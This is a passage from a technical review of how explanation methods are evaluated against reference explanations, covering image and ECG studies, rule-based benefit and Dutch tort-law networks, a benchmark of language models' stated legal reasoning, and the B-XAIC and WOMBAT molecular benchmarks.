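The four scores were intersection over union, the pointing game, mass inside and a distance between shapes, each in a continuous and a thresholded version. The main thresholded results use only the top 10 per cent of each explanation. A fifth score, mass outside, is 1 minus mass inside, so the rankings exclude it.

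For each explainer, Karagoz and colleagues ranked the four forms of reference by average score, once with the continuous versions and once with the thresholded ones. Kendall's τ compares the two rankings and runs from 1 (identical) to −1 (reversed). The table also gives the explainer with the best average when the reference is the full region.

| Dataset | Annotated test cases | Best explainer, continuous | Best explainer, thresholded | Kendall's τ | Explainers whose top reference form changed |
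|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes | 140 | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 1 of 4 |
| Brain scans | 1,000 | Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | 0.42 | 1 of 4 |
| Solid shapes | 210 | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | 0.42 | 2 of 4 |
| Chest scans | 50 | Saliency | Saliency | −0.17 | 3 of 4 |

Thresholding changed which method ranked first on two of the four datasets, including the solid shapes, where Integrated Gradients fell from first to third. The ranking also depended on the form of the reference. With thresholded scores on the flat shapes, Integrated Gradients ranked first against regions and points, Grad-CAM against boxes, and Guided Grad-CAM against boundaries, although all four references described the same shapes.

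The team also varied the threshold in ten steps, from the top 1 per cent of the explanation to all of it. The pointing game score barely changed, since the highest point is always included. The distance score changed most. It measures how far the worst-placed point of one shape lies from the other shape, so a few stray pixels can dominate it.

These results come from only four explainers, and the negative τ comes from 50 chest scans. When Karagoz and colleagues resampled the cases 1,000 times, their continuous results were very stable on the other three datasets, but on the chest scans one choice of score recurred in only 54 per cent of samples. The averages are also relative, because for each form of reference they sum to zero across the four explainers. A high value means that an explainer matched the reference better than the other three did, but all four may have matched it poorly.

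Karagoz and colleagues recommend choosing a score that suits the explainer's behaviour, for example overlap for explainers that highlight compact regions and mass or peak scores for more diffuse ones. But if evaluators did this separately for each explainer, each would be judged by the score that favours it, and the comparison would mean little. It seems better to base the choice on the written rule, scoring a region when a manual describes an area of the face and a single feature when a criterion names one measurement. Karagoz and colleagues also recommend using more than one kind of score and reporting how results vary with the threshold, which is sound advice for any comparison.

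### What to settle before scoring

*Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues, 2026) compares explanations with the segments that two experts had marked in 20 electrocardiograms. The study tried four explainers, three ways of handling negative weights, and thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The combination was chosen after seeing the results, by taking the highest average Dice score on those same 20 cases. The Dice score is twice the size of the overlap between the explanation's segments and the experts' segments, divided by the sum of their sizes. Explanations projected onto a three-dimensional reconstruction of the heart's electrical activity reached 0.56, compared with 0.47 for the ordinary recording.

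Dobiczek and colleagues computed the confidence intervals, 0.51 to 0.62 and 0.44 to 0.52, after the selection, so the intervals do not account for it. The size of the Dice scores is also hard to judge. Highlighting an entire recording gives a score of 2r/(1 + r), where r is the share that the experts marked, and this reaches 0.56 when r is 0.39. A third set of explanations, from a model trained directly on the three-dimensional signal, had a Dice score of 0.49, slightly above that for the ordinary recording. Yet its rank correlation with the experts' marks was only 0.03, compared with 0.18 for the ordinary recording. A tuned threshold can evidently produce a decent overlap even when the weights hardly follow the experts' marks.

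*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* makes a similar selection. It tries ten ways of merging each pixel's colour channels into one weight and reports the best for each explainer and score. With about 140,000 questions, luck matters much less than with 20 recordings, but the results still show every explainer with its most favourable setting.

An evaluator should therefore fix the procedure before running any explainer, or tune it on cases kept out of the test. The procedure includes the form of the reference, the main score and the reason for choosing it, the threshold, and how to handle negative weights, scaling and ties. It also includes what to do when a rule allows several references. CLEVR-XAI builds three for each complex question because there is no unique definition of a relevant object. The narrowest covers the objects that the question singles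 out, and the broadest covers every object that any step of the question picks out. Accepting the best match among several references is legitimate, but it raises the chance level. Some cases need their own scoring rule. For example, recall would mean dividing by zero for molecules in which nothing should stand out, and ordinary recall is too strict for long protein regions.

The report should then give the size of the references, the chance level, at least one stronger baseline, the spread of scores across cases, and the results at neighbouring thresholds. It should also include a faithfulness test, reported separately from the matching scores. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which introduces an explainer for images, tests faithfulness by removing the highlighted pixels from an image or restoring them, and reporting how the prediction changes. It cautions that these altered images are unlike anything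 the model has seen.

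## Rules that define the right decision: benefits, tort law and policies

The hospital protocol estimates whether a patient has an infection, and the estimate can be wrong. A statute or policy defines the right decision. If the law grants a benefit to women from the age of 60, a woman of 61 meets the age condition because of the law, and there is no separate fact about her entitlement that the rule could get wrong. When a model's decision conflicts with a correctly applied rule of this kind, the model is wrong.

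The weak point is the translation of legal language into rules a program can apply. Translators can misplace a threshold or leave out an exception at many points in real legislation. *Logic Programming for Large Scale Applications in Law* describes the representation problems that Bench-Capon, Robinson and colleagues met after they began putting the United Kingdom's Supplementary Benefit legislation into logic in 1986.

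Other legal terms cannot be translated at all because they have open texture, which means that their meaning does not settle every new case. "Proper social conduct" in Dutch law is an example. Bench-Capon and Visser call the problem pervasive in *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems*. A program can take "breached proper social conduct" as a yes-or-no input, but a person still has to decide the answer, so expert judgement is needed to describe the case rather than to write the rule.

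### A benefit with six conditions

An experiment from 1993 shows how far a model can get without following the rule that defines its task. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, wanted to know whether a neural network trained on past decisions would pick up the reasons behind them. He invented the rule himself, because nobody can judge a network's reasons in a field that nobody understands. A pensioner could claim the cost of visiting a spouse in hospital if he or she:

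- was at least 60 (women) or 65 (men);
- had paid at least four of the last five yearly contributions;
- was the patient's spouse;
- was not absent from the UK;
- had capital of no more than £3,000;
- lived within 50 miles of the hospital if the spouse was an in-patient, or beyond 50 miles if the spouse was an out-patient.

These conditions use 12 features of a case. Bench-Capon added 52 noise features with no effect on the outcome. Half of his 2,400 training cases were eligible. For each condition, the ineligible half contained 200 cases built to fail it, with their other values chosen at random. He trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers (layers of intermediate numbers between input and output) and tested them on 2,000 new cases made in the same way. The networks were right in 99.25, 98.90 and 98.75 per cent of cases, respectively.

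Bench-Capon then gave the networks cases that met every other condition and varied the age from 0 to 100. The networks with one and two hidden layers approved nearly everyone, including small children. The network with three hidden layers responded to age, but it approved people who were far too young and treated men and women as if their pension ages were 15 years apart instead of five. It was also the least accurate of the three. When he varied distance and patient type in the same way, all three networks approved everyone.

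So networks that were about 99 per cent accurate had failed to learn two of the six conditions. This was possible because each ineligible case was built to fail one condition and had random values for the others. A case built to fail the distance condition will usually fail some other condition too, and a network that has learned the other condition will reject the case anyway. Bench-Capon calculated the effect by assuming that each condition fails half the time when its values are random. A network that has learned only the spouse condition, and treats the rest as satisfied, rejects the 200 cases built to fail that condition and half of the other 1,000. In general, a network that has learned k of the six conditions will wrongly approve 200 × (6 − k) / 2ᵏ of the ineligible cases.

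| Conditions learned | Ineligible cases rejected, out of 1,200 | Accuracy on all 2,400 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 79.2% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 1,125 | 96.9% |
| 4 | 1,175 | 99.0% |

Four conditions are therefore enough to decide about 98.95 per cent of the cases correctly, which is close to the networks' own accuracy. The networks' accuracy dropped to between 72 and 77 per cent on cases that failed exactly one condition, where a network that missed that failure had no other to detect.

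Bench-Capon retrained the networks on ineligible cases that each failed a single condition. On such cases, the network with three hidden layers never got much above 80 per cent, but the other two reached about 98 per cent and came closer to the correct rules. They now accepted women from about age 45 and men from about 50, which is 15 years too early but has the right gap between the sexes. Their distance threshold was about 40 miles instead of 50. Their accuracy on the original kind of test hardly changed, at 99.25 and 99.00 per cent, so that test alone would not have shown whether a network used age or ignored it.

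Bench-Capon had to know the rule already to build the better training set. He thought real claims might resemble that set anyway, because people with no chance of a benefit seldom apply, but he did not consider this argument conclusive. His approach is therefore useful for checking a model against a written rule, but not for discovering an unknown one.

### Test sets that isolate one condition

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software and up to 50,000 training cases, running everything 50 times. They also turned Bench-Capon's probing into a general method, which they compare to unit testing, where programmers test each component separately. The evaluator first checks that the model is accurate enough to be worth examining, then builds a dedicated test set for each condition of interest. In each set, every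 other condition is satisfied, so the condition under test alone determines the right answer, and a model can do well only if it has learned that condition.

The table gives average accuracy for networks with one hidden layer. "Mixed" cases are ineligible for one or more reasons, as in Bench-Capon's original data, and "single" cases are ineligible for exactly one. The last two rows are calculated for comparison. One gives the accuracy of a hypothetical network that applies four conditions perfectly and always treats age and distance as satisfied. The other gives the highest accuracy possible from giving every case the same answer.

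| Training cases | Mixed test | Single test | Age set | Distance set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 mixed | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 2,400 single | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 mixed | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000 single | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |
| Age and distance ignored | 99.8% | 83.3% | 42.5% | 50.0% |
| Best constant answer | 50.0% | 50.0% | 57.5% | 50.0% |

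The imaginary network scores even higher on the mixed test than Bench-Capon estimated, because some conditions fail more than half the time under random values. For example, only 6 of the 32 possible contribution records pass. An accuracy of 99.8 per cent is therefore no evidence that a network uses age or distance. The networks trained on mixed cases score below 83.3 per cent on the single test, so they must also have learned at least one of the other four conditions imperfectly.

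Choosing the right kind of training cases improved the networks more than adding cases did. Networks trained on 2,400 single-failure cases did far better on both dedicated sets than networks trained on 50,000 mixed ones. With 50,000 single-failure cases, the output switched at the correct ages of 60 and 65. The networks also had the capacity to learn the two difficult conditions from mixed cases. When Steging and colleagues reduced the rule to age and distance alone and removed the noise, networks trained on mixed cases scored about 98 per cent or more on both dedicated sets.

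Even this small rule changed slightly when it was written as a formula. Bench-Capon's wording admits a claimant with exactly £3,000, but Steging and colleagues' formula excludes one. The difference affects about one artificial claimant in 10,000, but real people may well keep their savings exactly at a legal limit.

### Dutch tort law

Steging and colleagues also used a real law, articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the Dutch civil code, which determine when a person must repair damage caused to someone else. They took the structure from Verheij (2017), in *Formalizing Arguments, Rules and Cases*, and expressed it with ten yes-or-no features. There is a duty to repair if all of these conditions hold:

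- There is damage.
- The act caused it.
- The act is imputable to the person, through fault, by law or by common opinion.
- The act was unlawful, because it breached an unwritten rule of proper conduct, or because it breached a right or a statutory duty without justification.
- If the act breached a statutory duty, that duty was meant to protect against this kind of damage. The law firm Law & More gives this as the requirement of article 6:163.

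The formula for unlawfulness departs from the text of the law. Article 6:162 makes an exception for justified acts, whether they violate a right, a statutory duty or an unwritten rule of proper conduct, but the formula applies the exception only to rights and statutory duties. There may be a good reason for this, since a justified act arguably does not breach proper conduct. Under the formula, there is a duty to repair in 112 of the 1,024 possible combinations of features. If the exception also covered unwritten rules, there would be no duty in 42 of those 112. A network trained on the literal reading of the article could therefore look wrong in all 42 when checked against the formula.

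The networks trained on 5,000 cases learned the formula perfectly or almost perfectly, but those cases covered every combination, so a lookup table could have done the same. The networks trained on only 500 cases, which covered about 35 per cent of the combinations, are more informative. Half of those cases involved a duty to repair.

| Hidden layers | Balanced test | All 1,024 combinations | Unlawfulness set | Imputability set |
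|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| 2 | 99.0% | 98.3% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| 3 | 98.2% | 96.8% | 93.0% | 91.5% |
| Always "duty" | 50.0% | 10.9% | 66.7% | 87.5% |

The scores on the imputability set are less impressive when compared with the last row of the table. The act is imputable in seven out of eight cases in that set, so a network could ignore the condition and still score 87.5 per cent. Steging and colleagues found that the networks made their mistakes in the remaining eighth. They report that the networks wrongly imposed a duty in 87.5 per cent of these non-imputable cases, but the accuracies in the table imply a figure between 45 and 70 per cent. Either figure supports their conclusion that networks with high overall accuracy had learned this condition badly. The same calculation for the unlawfulness set gives errors in 13 to 22 per cent of the lawful cases.

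The composition of the training data probably accounts for the difference between the two conditions. Of the 912 combinations without a duty to repair, 56 fail only because the act was lawful, and 16 fail only because it was not imputable. A training set with 250 such combinations would contain about 15 of the first kind and four of the second. As with the benefit, the networks were trained on very few cases in which imputability made any difference.

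### When an explainer can be blamed

All these tests examine the model without involving an explainer. They check the assumption behind rule agreement, that the model follows the rule. An evaluator needs to know whether it does before blaming an explainer for a mismatch. One alternative is to build a model by hand so that it must follow the rule.

In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied two popular explainers, SHAP and LIME, to the benefit networks. SHAP estimates Shapley values. LIME makes small changes to a case, records how the output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The researchers averaged the SHAP values over 500 mixed cases and examined 120 individual LIME explanations, which did not contradict the SHAP results.

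For the network trained on 2,400 mixed cases, sex and patient type were not among SHAP's 20 most important features, and distance ranked no higher than the noise. Judged by the rule, SHAP missed three of the 12 relevant features. But the network scored 50.1 per cent on the distance set, the same as if it had not used distance or patient type. For at least those two features, the network caused the lower agreement with the rule, and an evaluator who blamed SHAP would have penalised a correct explanation.

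The network trained on 50,000 mixed cases led to the opposite problem. SHAP now ranked distance and patient type high. Only sex remained low, which is reasonable because it matters only between the ages of 60 and 65. An evaluator would therefore have seen almost complete agreement with the rule. Yet the network scored only 64.4 per cent on the distance set, so it used the right features but did not combine them as the rule requires. Here too, SHAP's ranking may have been accurate. An attribution shows how much each feature counted but not how the features worked together, so even a perfect match with the list of relevant features cannot establish that a model applies the rule.

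Bench-Capon had found a similar limit in an early explainer of his own. He trained a reversed network to predict the features from the decision, then ranked the features by how far their values moved from the neutral 0.5. Ten of the top 12 were relevant, compared with about two expected by chance. The top 12 left out the other two relevant features, distance and patient type, because either value of one can go with eligibility, depending on the other. The ranking was also unsuitable for judging the original classifier, because he had trained the reversed network from scratch on the cases.

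The reference explanation can differ from case to case even when the rule is fixed. Steging and colleagues give the example of an eligible woman of 84 who had paid four of her five contributions. LIME and SHAP both correctly gave her sex little importance, because she was old enough under the threshold for either sex. Scoring them against a reference that listed all 12 features would have penalised them for this.

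### Checking the stated grounds of language models

The benefit and tort networks output only a decision. Language models also write out their reasoning, so an evaluator can compare the stated grounds with the rule directly. In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for 452 cases of four kinds: questions about policies, inferences from contracts, applications of administrative rules, and basketball player transactions under the NBA's collective bargaining agreement. They presented the contract and transaction cases in three versions, one with only the relevant passages, one with misleadingly similar passages added, and one with longer excerpts from the original documents. Six open-weight models with 8 to 120 billion parameters answered every prompt 16 times, which gave 86,784 responses.

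Each case has a reference that sets out the conditions to judge, the support each judgement needs, and how the judgements combine into a decision. The comparison with it takes two steps. In the claim extraction step, a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lists what the written reasoning expressly states about rules, conditions, evidence and their combination. It sees neither the reference nor the separately recorded final decision, and its instructions forbid it to repair mistakes or fill gaps. A conventional program then compares the extracted claims with the reference in five checks:

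- **Rule use:** each judgement rests on the rule that governs it.
- **Condition:** the reasoning states every required judgement, and each one is correct.
- **Evidence:** the supplied facts support the judgements.
- **Aggregation:** the reasoning combines all the required judgements in the prescribed way, and the result agrees with the final decision.
- **Outcome:** the final decision is correct.

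A response has complete grounds if it passes all five. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which two responses correctly reject a claim. One cites a missed deadline, although the claimant had a valid waiver. The other recognises the waiver and rejects the claim because the policy does not cover it. Only the second response has complete grounds, but both would score the same on accuracy.

The main measure is the gap, which is the share of correct answers with incomplete grounds:

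gap = correct responses with incomplete grounds / correct responses that could be checked

A required claim missing from the reasoning counts as incomplete. Both numbers exclude responses that the extraction step could not process. The gap covers only correct answers, so it is not the difference between a model's accuracy and its rate of complete grounds.

The gap averaged 40.2 per cent, ranging from 24.8 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B to 76.7 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama. The larger model in each of the three families had the smaller gap, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better, but Zhao and colleagues did not test those as generators. They first asked the models for citations but not for every ground. When they repeated the experiment and explicitly asked for every condition, rule, piece of evidence and step, the gap fell by an average of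 only 2.0 percentage points in free prose and 1.3 in a structured format.

Failures of rule use were the most common. Among the correct but incomplete responses, 31.8 per cent failed on rule use alone: they judged every condition correctly and on adequate evidence but did not connect at least one judgement to the rule that governs it. Some of these failures may be matters of presentation, but others are clearly errors of substance. In one case, a benefit required that an applicant's father had received treatment for a disability and had probably left the army because of it. The only facts given were that he had served and had lost a leg. The model inferred without support that he was "likely discharged", but its final answer of "insufficient evidence" was still correct because there was no information about treatment.

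Three language models acting as judges gave that response probabilities of 0.90, 0.98 and 0.90 of having complete grounds. Zhao and colleagues also found poor performance across 18 existing evaluators, including 15 language models given a written list of the requirements. The best evaluator separated correct answers with complete grounds from correct answers with incomplete grounds with an AUROC of 57.26 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. A 9-billion-parameter model that the team trained on the benchmark's labels reached 69.24 per cent, while the same model trained only to recognise correct answers reached 58.87.

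The trained evaluator is still a weak detector. Among responses with correct answers, it caught about a third of the incomplete ones at its chosen threshold and wrongly flagged about a sixth of the complete ones. It also had the advantage of learning the benchmark's standard from thousands of examples, whereas the other evaluators had at most a description of it.

Three legal professionals reviewed 720 responses, and their majority verdict matched the automatic label in 87.08 per cent of them (Cohen's kappa 0.739). Agreement was highest for contracts, at 98 per cent, and lowest for the basketball transactions, at 79 per cent. The reviewers initially left 104 responses unresolved, which were settled in another round of review. Because the reviewers could see the reference, their agreement is better evidence that the program applied the reference correctly than that the reference itself is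 correct.

### Short arguments and hidden causes

Some responses that count as incomplete contain sound arguments. In one contract case, the right answer was "negative" if the contract contradicted any of three conditions. The model judged all three correctly and concluded that the answer was negative because the contract contradicted one. A lawyer would accept that as a proof, but the response failed the aggregation check because its conclusion did not mention the role of the other two conditions.

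Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their standard is stricter than logical sufficiency. When they dropped the aggregation check, the average gap fell only from 40.2 to 35.7 per cent. Some short arguments remained in the count, because a response that stops at the first decisive condition also fails the condition check. But of the 4,187 correct responses with incomplete grounds, the team counted only 391 with a missing condition. The strict treatment of short arguments therefore seems to explain less than half of the gap.

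Whether a short argument should pass depends on the decision and on who will read the explanation. If approval requires six conditions, a valid argument for it must cover all six. A refusal needs only one failed condition, so a checker could accept an argument that cites any failed condition. An applicant might still want the full list of failed conditions, because if she is told only that her savings are too high, she may spend them, apply again, and then learn that she also lives too far away.

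A more basic limitation is that the benchmark assesses the reasoning a model writes, which may not be what caused its answer. In one of the policy cases, a buyer wanted to reclaim value added tax on a computer for private use, which the rule did not allow. The model's reasoning correctly concluded that the buyer was not eligible and that the answer should be "negative", but its final answer was "positive", so the written reasoning clearly did not determine the answer. Even when the two agree, something else could have caused the answer, and the benchmark might not reveal it.

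An evaluator could test the language model the way Bench-Capon tested networks, by taking a case that satisfies every condition, changing one fact so that a single condition fails, and checking whether the model's decision changes along with its stated grounds. If the model cites the distance condition but approves applicants at any distance, the stated ground misdescribes its decisions, even if it matches the policy. The three versions of each case in *RGDT-Bench* can't be used for this test, because Zhao and colleagues varied the surrounding text but kept the correct decision the same.

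## Chemical patterns, and telling an explainer's error from a model's shortcut

In chemistry, unlike in benefit and tort law, a program can apply a rule to millions of real cases without anyone having to interpret the rule's terms. A drawing of a molecule is a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and a graph neural network (GNN) takes this graph as input. Each atom starts with a list of numbers describing it. Each layer updates an atom's numbers using messages from its neighbours, so after three layers the numbers can reflect atoms up to three bonds away. A final step, the readout, combines all the atoms' numbers into one prediction.

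Chemists can write a pattern in SMARTS, a notation for pieces of molecules, and software can search a molecule for every copy of it. If the software finds any, it labels the molecule positive and marks the atoms in all the copies as the reference explanation. If it finds none, the label is negative and the reference is usually empty. An evaluator trains a network to predict the labels, runs an explainer on the network, and checks whether the explainer gave the marked atoms the most weight.

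### Labels from rules and labels from experiments

When software assigns the labels in this way, the pattern is the whole cause of the label. Other benchmarks take their labels from laboratory experiments and add the pattern afterwards, as a hypothesis about the cause. The best-known example is MUTAG, a set of about 200 molecules, each labelled by whether it causes mutations. Evaluators often use the nitro group, a nitrogen atom with two oxygens, as the reference. Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, point out that such labels may also depend on subtler factors, so nobody can assign the reference with certainty.

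The MUTAG data come from a 1991 paper by Debnath and colleagues about aromatic nitro compounds, whose title links the compounds' activity to hydrophobicity and molecular orbital energies. If every molecule in the set has a nitro group, as the title suggests, the group's presence cannot separate the mutagenic molecules from the rest. A network that predicts the labels well must then use something else, and a faithful explanation will disagree with the reference.

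*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) provides some evidence on the other side. It compared two ways of scoring explainers on three datasets, including a variant of MUTAG. One used reference explanations, and the other tested whether the highlighted part was necessary and sufficient for the network's prediction. The two sets of scores were strongly correlated. This gives some reassurance that reference explanations can identify which explainers do better on average, but it cannot show that the reference was right for any particular molecule.

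### When a mismatch is not the explainer's fault

When a rule generates the labels, we know what determines each label, but we still don't know what the network uses to predict it. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer made this argument in 2021 in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* and warned of several kinds of pitfalls.

*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) notes that a network may be a weak predictor and use an entirely different rationale from the intended pattern, in which case the reference cannot be used to judge explanations of that network.

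A network may also need only part of the pattern. Suppose the pattern is a "house", a square of four nodes with a fifth node as the roof. If nothing else in the data contains a triangle, a network could recognise the house by its triangle alone. An explainer that faithfully highlights the triangle's three nodes would then have a recall of only 0.6, because the house has five. In a tutorial on explaining GNNs, Khan and Mobaraki (2023) list such redundant evidence and weak models among the field's difficulties.

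The opposite problem is that a trivial method can score well. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* found that on some benchmarks, picking nodes or edges at random recovers the reference. Patterns often cover much of a small molecule, so random picks are likely to land on them. Rare elements also make it easy to score well. If the task is to detect boron, a program that ranks atoms by how rare their element is will usually put boron first without examining the network.

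### B-XAIC and its seven tasks

Proszewska and colleagues tried to avoid these pitfalls with tasks simple enough for a network to learn properly. They sampled 50,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds, and used software to label them for seven tasks. Three tasks are to detect boron, phosphorus, and any of four halogens. A fourth is to detect indole, a double ring common in natural compounds. A fifth is to detect any of the 480 PAINS patterns, which chemists associate with false positives in drug screening. The label for this task depends only on whether a molecule contains a pattern, not on whether it actually causes false positives. The last two tasks are to detect molecules with more than four rings and molecules with a ring of more than six atoms.

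The table gives results for the graph isomorphism network (GIN), the most accurate type of GNN tested. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the positive and negative classes.

| Task | Positive molecules | Share of atoms in the reference | Macro-F1 | F1 after replacing the pattern's atoms with carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boron | 2.2% | 4% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Phosphorus | 13.2% | 4% | 99.9% | 0.9% |
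| Halogens | 55.9% | 6% | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| Indole | 36.8% | 31% | 98.2% | 8.6% |
| PAINS | 32.9% | 34% | 91.9% | 39.6% |
| More than four rings | 30.1% | 64% | 99.5% | not tested |
| Ring of more than six atoms | 5.7% | 27% | 70.0% | not tested |

Proszewska and colleagues report that the network's F1 exceeds 92 per cent on every task, but that figure is an average weighted by class size. On the large-ring task, a program that always answered "no" would score 91.6 per cent on this measure, and the network scored 93.0. The weighted and macro figures together imply an F1 of only about 44 per cent for the class of molecules with a large ring. The network has not learned this rule, so an explainer that fails to find the large ring may be describing the network correctly.

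The other tasks have better evidence about whether the network used a shortcut. When Proszewska and colleagues replaced the pattern's atoms with carbon and kept the old labels, the network almost stopped detecting boron, phosphorus and halogens. They also built random molecules, some chemically impossible, in which a shortcut based on the atoms usually found with boron or chlorine would fail. The network still scored 98 per cent or more on the three single-atom tasks and on indole.

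The replacement test is less conclusive for larger patterns. Eight of the nine atoms in an indole core are already carbon, so the replacement changed only the nitrogen. The fall in F1 shows that the network relies on the nitrogen, but not how much it uses the other eight atoms, which the reference also marks. With PAINS, the network probably still flagged about a quarter of the altered molecules, so it must have been using something besides the replaced atoms.

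### Molecules where nothing should stand out

Ordinary scores such as AUROC need at least one atom in the reference, so they don't work for molecules without the pattern. B-XAIC tests these molecules separately. If the pattern is boron, for example, and a molecule has none, no atom matters more than another, so the explainer should give them all similar weights. An explanation fails if any atom's weight lies outside the middle half of the weights by more than 1.5 times the width of that half. The score is the share of molecules that pass.

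In ring counting, a molecule can have a negative answer without having an empty reference. About 70 per cent of the molecules have four rings or fewer, but only 1.3 per cent have an empty reference, presumably because any ring counts towards the total.

The next table shows the GIN network's average results over the seven tasks. A score of 0.5 in the last column is chance level.

| Explainer | Method | Pattern absent: share passing | Pattern present: AUROC |
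|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | modified gradients | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Saliency | gradients | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | gradients summed along a path | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| Shapley Value Sampling | estimated Shapley values | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Deconvolution | modified gradients | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| FlowX | contributions traced through messages | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| PGMExplainer | statistical model of how inputs affect predictions | 0.98 | 0.76 |
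| SubgraphX | search for an influential piece of the molecule | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| GNNExplainer | learned mask over the graph | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| FastDnX | explanation of a simpler copy of the network | 0.12 | 0.69 |

Gradient methods were best at finding a pattern but often highlighted something when there was none. PGMExplainer and SubgraphX were worse at finding patterns but less likely to highlight something when there was none. The trade-off was most extreme for PGExplainer, which scores only bonds. It had the best AUROC for bonds, 0.72, but passed the test on only 2 per cent of molecules without the pattern.

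The pass rates warrant some caution because the test misses large errors. Suppose an explainer gives the atoms it highlights a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. If it highlights a fifth of the atoms, the middle half of the weights is all zeros, so the highlighted atoms count as outliers. If it highlights a third, the middle half runs from 0 to 1, so nothing is an outlier and the explanation passes. This may benefit methods that select large pieces of a molecule, as SubgraphX can.

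Explanation scores also depend on the network being explained. Proszewska and colleagues compared several types of GNN and found that on the more complex tasks, better networks had better-scoring explanations. The correlation was 0.93 for ring counting, 0.80 for indole, 0.73 for large rings and 0.50 for PAINS. It was close to zero for the single-atom tasks, which nearly all the networks had mastered. On indole, a graph attention network reached a macro-F1 of only 67 per cent, so it would make little sense to judge its explainers against the full pattern.

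To reduce this effect, Proszewska and colleagues rescored the explainers using only correct predictions. On PAINS and large rings, all but one result changed by at most 0.06, and the researchers attribute the remaining differences to the explainers. But a model can predict correctly without using the intended reason, as Bench-Capon's benefit networks showed.

### WOMBAT and its hand-built networks

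In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 GNNs by hand, instead of training them, so that each detects one pattern. This removed the doubt about what a trained network has learned. Two of the researchers had also worked on B-XAIC.

A small pattern shows how this works. Pattern 12 is a carbon atom with one hydrogen, a double bond to oxygen and a single bond to some other atom. An atom's starting numbers record its element and how many hydrogens it has. The message from one atom to another is a product of three terms:

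message = ReLU(sender × W₁) × ReLU(receiver × W₂) × ReLU(bond × W₃)

The W's are the hand-set weights, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The product is zero unless the sender, the receiver and the bond are all of the right kind, so multiplication acts as a logical "and". Each atom then adds up its messages. The network can count by subtracting a constant from this sum. If it subtracts 3, only an atom with at least four matching neighbours stays above zero.

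For Pattern 12, a single layer computes two features. Feature A is active at a carbon with one hydrogen and a double bond to oxygen, and feature B at a carbon with one hydrogen and a single bond to anything. The readout multiplies A and B at each atom and gives a positive answer if the product is above zero anywhere. The answer is positive for acetaldehyde (CH₃–CHO), because its second carbon has both features, but not for acetone (CH₃–CO–CH₃), because its middle carbon has no hydrogen. Larger patterns need more layers, up to seven.

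Matuszek and colleagues built each network with two alternative readouts. The maximum readout takes the largest product p at any atom. The combined readout multiplies (1 − p) over all the atoms and subtracts the result from 1, which keeps the output between 0 and 1. With either readout, the networks made no mistakes on millions of real molecules from the PubChem database. The test set for each pattern had more than 5 million molecules that lacked the pattern, including near misses that shared much of its local structure.

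Each network implements its pattern, so the pattern describes both the network and the label. The table shows the explainers' average AUROC over the 14 networks.

| Explainer | Maximum readout | Combined readout |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley Value Sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| Saliency | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 |
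| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |

Saliency fell from near perfect to chance although the rule and the answers stayed the same. It measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the input, and under the combined readout the output is at its ceiling, where the computed gradient is zero. Under the maximum readout, if a molecule contains several copies of the pattern, the gradient reaches only one of them, so the explainer leaves out the rest.

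Shapley Value Sampling did worse on larger patterns. For Pattern 3, which covers about 68 per cent of the atoms in the average molecule that contains it, the explainer ranked every pattern atom above every other atom in only 3 of 22 molecules. Taking more samples improved its results. GNNExplainer was harder to improve. Matuszek and colleagues tried 50,000 combinations of settings on one molecule with a simple pattern, and none gave a correct explanation.

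PGExplainer is a small trained network that scores each bond from the final numbers of the two atoms at its ends. It failed because most of those numbers are zero in the hand-built networks, both inside and outside the pattern, so it could not tell the bonds apart. It did well only on Pattern 12, where it had learned a shortcut of its own. A carbon with feature A nearly always has feature B too, so PGExplainer relied on A alone and wrongly highlighted formyl anions, rare ions that have A but not B. If the network being explained had been trained rather than hand-built, an evaluator could easily have attributed the shortcut to that network.

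### A network built to make Integrated Gradients fail

Integrated Gradients was the best explainer under the combined readout, but it still made mistakes, which Matuszek and colleagues traced to individual weights. Integrated Gradients runs the network on faded versions of the molecule, from blank to full strength, and adds up each atom's influence across them. An atom can therefore receive credit even if it matters only in the faded versions.

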